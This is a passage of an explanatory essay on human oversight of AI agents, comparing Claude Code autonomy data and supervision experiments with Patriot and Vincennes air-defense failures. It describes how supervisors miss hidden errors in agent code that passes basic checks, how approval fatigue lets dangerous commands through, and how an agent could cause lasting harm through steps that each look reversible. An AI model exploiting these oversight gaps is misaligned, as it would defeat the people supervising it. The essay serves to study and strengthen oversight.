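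In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is a move from in the loop to on the loop.

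That may be right, but most of these interruptions probably weren't made to stop something dangerous. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In a broader sample of Anthropic's customers, people were also less involved in harder work, with some part in 67 percent of the agents' actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest ones.

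*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a mistake that nothing on the screen reveals. Thirty-six people who knew some Python programming supervised a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code passed the basic checks but contained a hidden error, and the participants fixed the error in 28 of them. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

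Participants' suspicion wore off quickly. They caught the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, the doubts of the Patriot officers who ignored 15 missile tracks the day after the F/A-18 shootdown might also have faded quickly.

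Feedback may have helped participants fix more errors. The share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent after they saw their results halfway through, although by then they also knew the test better. Better programmers caught more errors, but people who often used AI agents did no better than others. This supports Hawley's view that a supervisor needs deep knowledge of the work itself. However, these are laboratory results, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks.

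### Keeping a person's approval for each action

The best argument for individual approval is that the system does not fire by default when people are silent or confused. If the batteries in the F/A-18 case had been in semi-automatic mode, the order to bring launchers to ready would not have fired a missile. Even if the tactical director had misunderstood the situation, he would have had a chance to correct himself. Individual approval also requires a particular person to decide on each action and answer for it.

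One objection to requiring human approval is that people approve too easily. Rogers approved firing on Iran Air 655, and the captain of the Gettysburg approved the shot that brought down a US Navy jet in 2024. Thousands of simultaneous cyberattacks or a large salvo of missiles would also overwhelm anyone who had to approve each response.

Supporters can answer that people approve carelessly because they get too many trivial requests. Anthropic's data partly support this explanation. Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 percent of individual requests, though they may reject some plans for reasons of taste rather than safety. In the experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fewer requests would therefore help, but even early in a session, testers let through about five in six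 dangerous commands.

Individual approval makes the most sense for rare, irreversible actions when there is time to check them against other evidence. In Anthropic's study of agent use, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, so a person could review all of those and leave the rest to the machine. But the study looked at each action separately, and an agent could do lasting harm through a series of steps that each look reversible. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

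### Setting rules and limits beforehand

People can also decide in advance what the machine may do and when it must stop, and then let it act. Aegis crews do this when they write and rehearse their rules before a fight. Anthropic's automated check is similar. It is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

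The argument for this approach is that people think better when they are not under attack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found some support for it in a study of 48 people who supervised agents working on live websites. When people reviewed a plan, the agents took fewer problematic actions, but reviewing the plan did much less to help people stop a problematic action once it had appeared.

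The main objection is that a rule can depend on the same judgment that went wrong. After 2003 the Army restricted Patriot to manual mode against aircraft, but crews still typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, according to an Army manual cited by Brookings. The restriction would not have protected either jet, because the computer had classified both as missiles.

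A limit is stronger if it holds even when the system is wrong. Willison would rather keep agents away from data or tools they could use to do harm than rely on a check to recognize a bad command. A comparable rule for Patriot would forbid automatic fire into the routes that returning aircraft use, however the system classifies a target. An enemy who learned of the rule could attack along those routes, just as Crowe feared an attacker might hide in a civilian airway.

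People also remove limits that slow them down. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Patriot units likewise abandoned automatic mode during the 1991 war but later returned to it. Besides writing good limits, somebody therefore has to notice when users have turned them off.

### Whether Vincennes favors the machine

The Vincennes shootdown seems to support giving machines more control, because the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong when the computer had it right. Anthropic's experiment also seems to support this, since the automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

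In the Patriot cases, the computers themselves made the mistake, so a crew that trusted them more would have been no safer. Vincennes is weaker evidence for letting machines decide when to fire than it first appears. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but it did not decide whether the aircraft was a threat. If the Navy had let it fire automatically at any unidentified aircraft that came from Iran toward the ship and ignored warnings, it could have shot down the same airliner even with perfect data.

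The Vincennes case does support letting the machine override or check a person's decision. CSET describes a version of this in airliners. Airbus designs its aircraft to stop pilots from exceeding certain safe limits, while Boeing's aircraft warn pilots but let them go ahead. CSET considers both approaches successful when the manufacturer applies them consistently. An air defense computer could similarly block a launch, or at least require a second confirmation, if the crew reported that an aircraft was diving while the radar showed it climbing.

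Patriot's computer can already block a launch in one situation, because a valid encrypted IFF reply cancels the launch even if an operator has labeled the aircraft hostile. If either the crew or the computer could block any launch, the computer might have saved Iran Air 655, and a well-informed crew might have saved the Tornado. But such a system also lets more attackers through, since a mistaken block by either one is enough to hold fire.

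### Accepting the middle ground and narrowing its use

Hawley thought that systems like Patriot were stuck in a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase he took from a 2007 book by Donald Norman. The machine is too unreliable to work alone, and people can't supervise it well enough to catch its failures. He expected this to last for the foreseeable future. One response is to accept this limitation and use such systems in fewer places.

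Hawley did not go that far. He thought heavy automation was necessary against large missile attacks, but his three requirements for prudent use would rule out many deployments. Users must accept that the system is fallible and learn from experience when to trust it. Crews need real expertise, gained from hard cases. Developers must see people use the system while they can still revise the design, rather than at a final test when it is too late to change much. Some defenders already seem to apply the first requirement to AI. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that they remain cautious about handing security work to autonomous agents and that Microsoft expects trust to grow gradually.

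Restricting automatic operation to suitable conditions would have helped in 2003. The heavy missile attacks that would have justified automatic operation never came, but the Patriot crews kept working as if they would. Such a restriction is of little use unless someone is assigned to notice when the suitable conditions end.

Larry Lewis, who studied the Patriot shootdowns, suggested another way to choose where to use automation. If the defenders would lose only a machine by mistakenly delaying, they can wait for a better look, which he called "tactical patience". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, so they had a strong reason to fire. An operator protecting a replaceable server or an uncrewed drone has much less reason to hurry. The rule doesn't help when the system protects people, as most air defenses do.

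Critics of narrowing can point out that attackers will go wherever the defense is slow or absent. Hugging Face needed AI to investigate an intrusion by AI. Automation has also improved greatly since Hawley wrote in 2017, and in some tasks it now catches errors that most people miss. On this view, the middle ground is shrinking, and not using AI defenses would leave people less safe.

Hawley agreed that the technology was improving but did not think this solved the human problem. He had heard the argument that newer systems are different before, and imagined their supporters thinking, "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." Better technology may make the human problem worse by leaving supervisors with less practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberately pausing the agent's work, rotating supervisors before they tire, and making sure people keep practicing the underlying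 task.

CSET's account of Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen without that practice. In 2009, ice made the airliner's speed readings disagree, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots, who rarely had to handle such a situation by hand, stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic.

An organization that relies on a human veto can test whether it works. Fogarty proposed in 1988 that some target drones should fly like airliners, and Anthropic's researchers planted dangerous commands among routine ones. Managers of an AI defense could likewise insert a harmless imitation of a wrong action from time to time and count how many supervisors refuse it in time.
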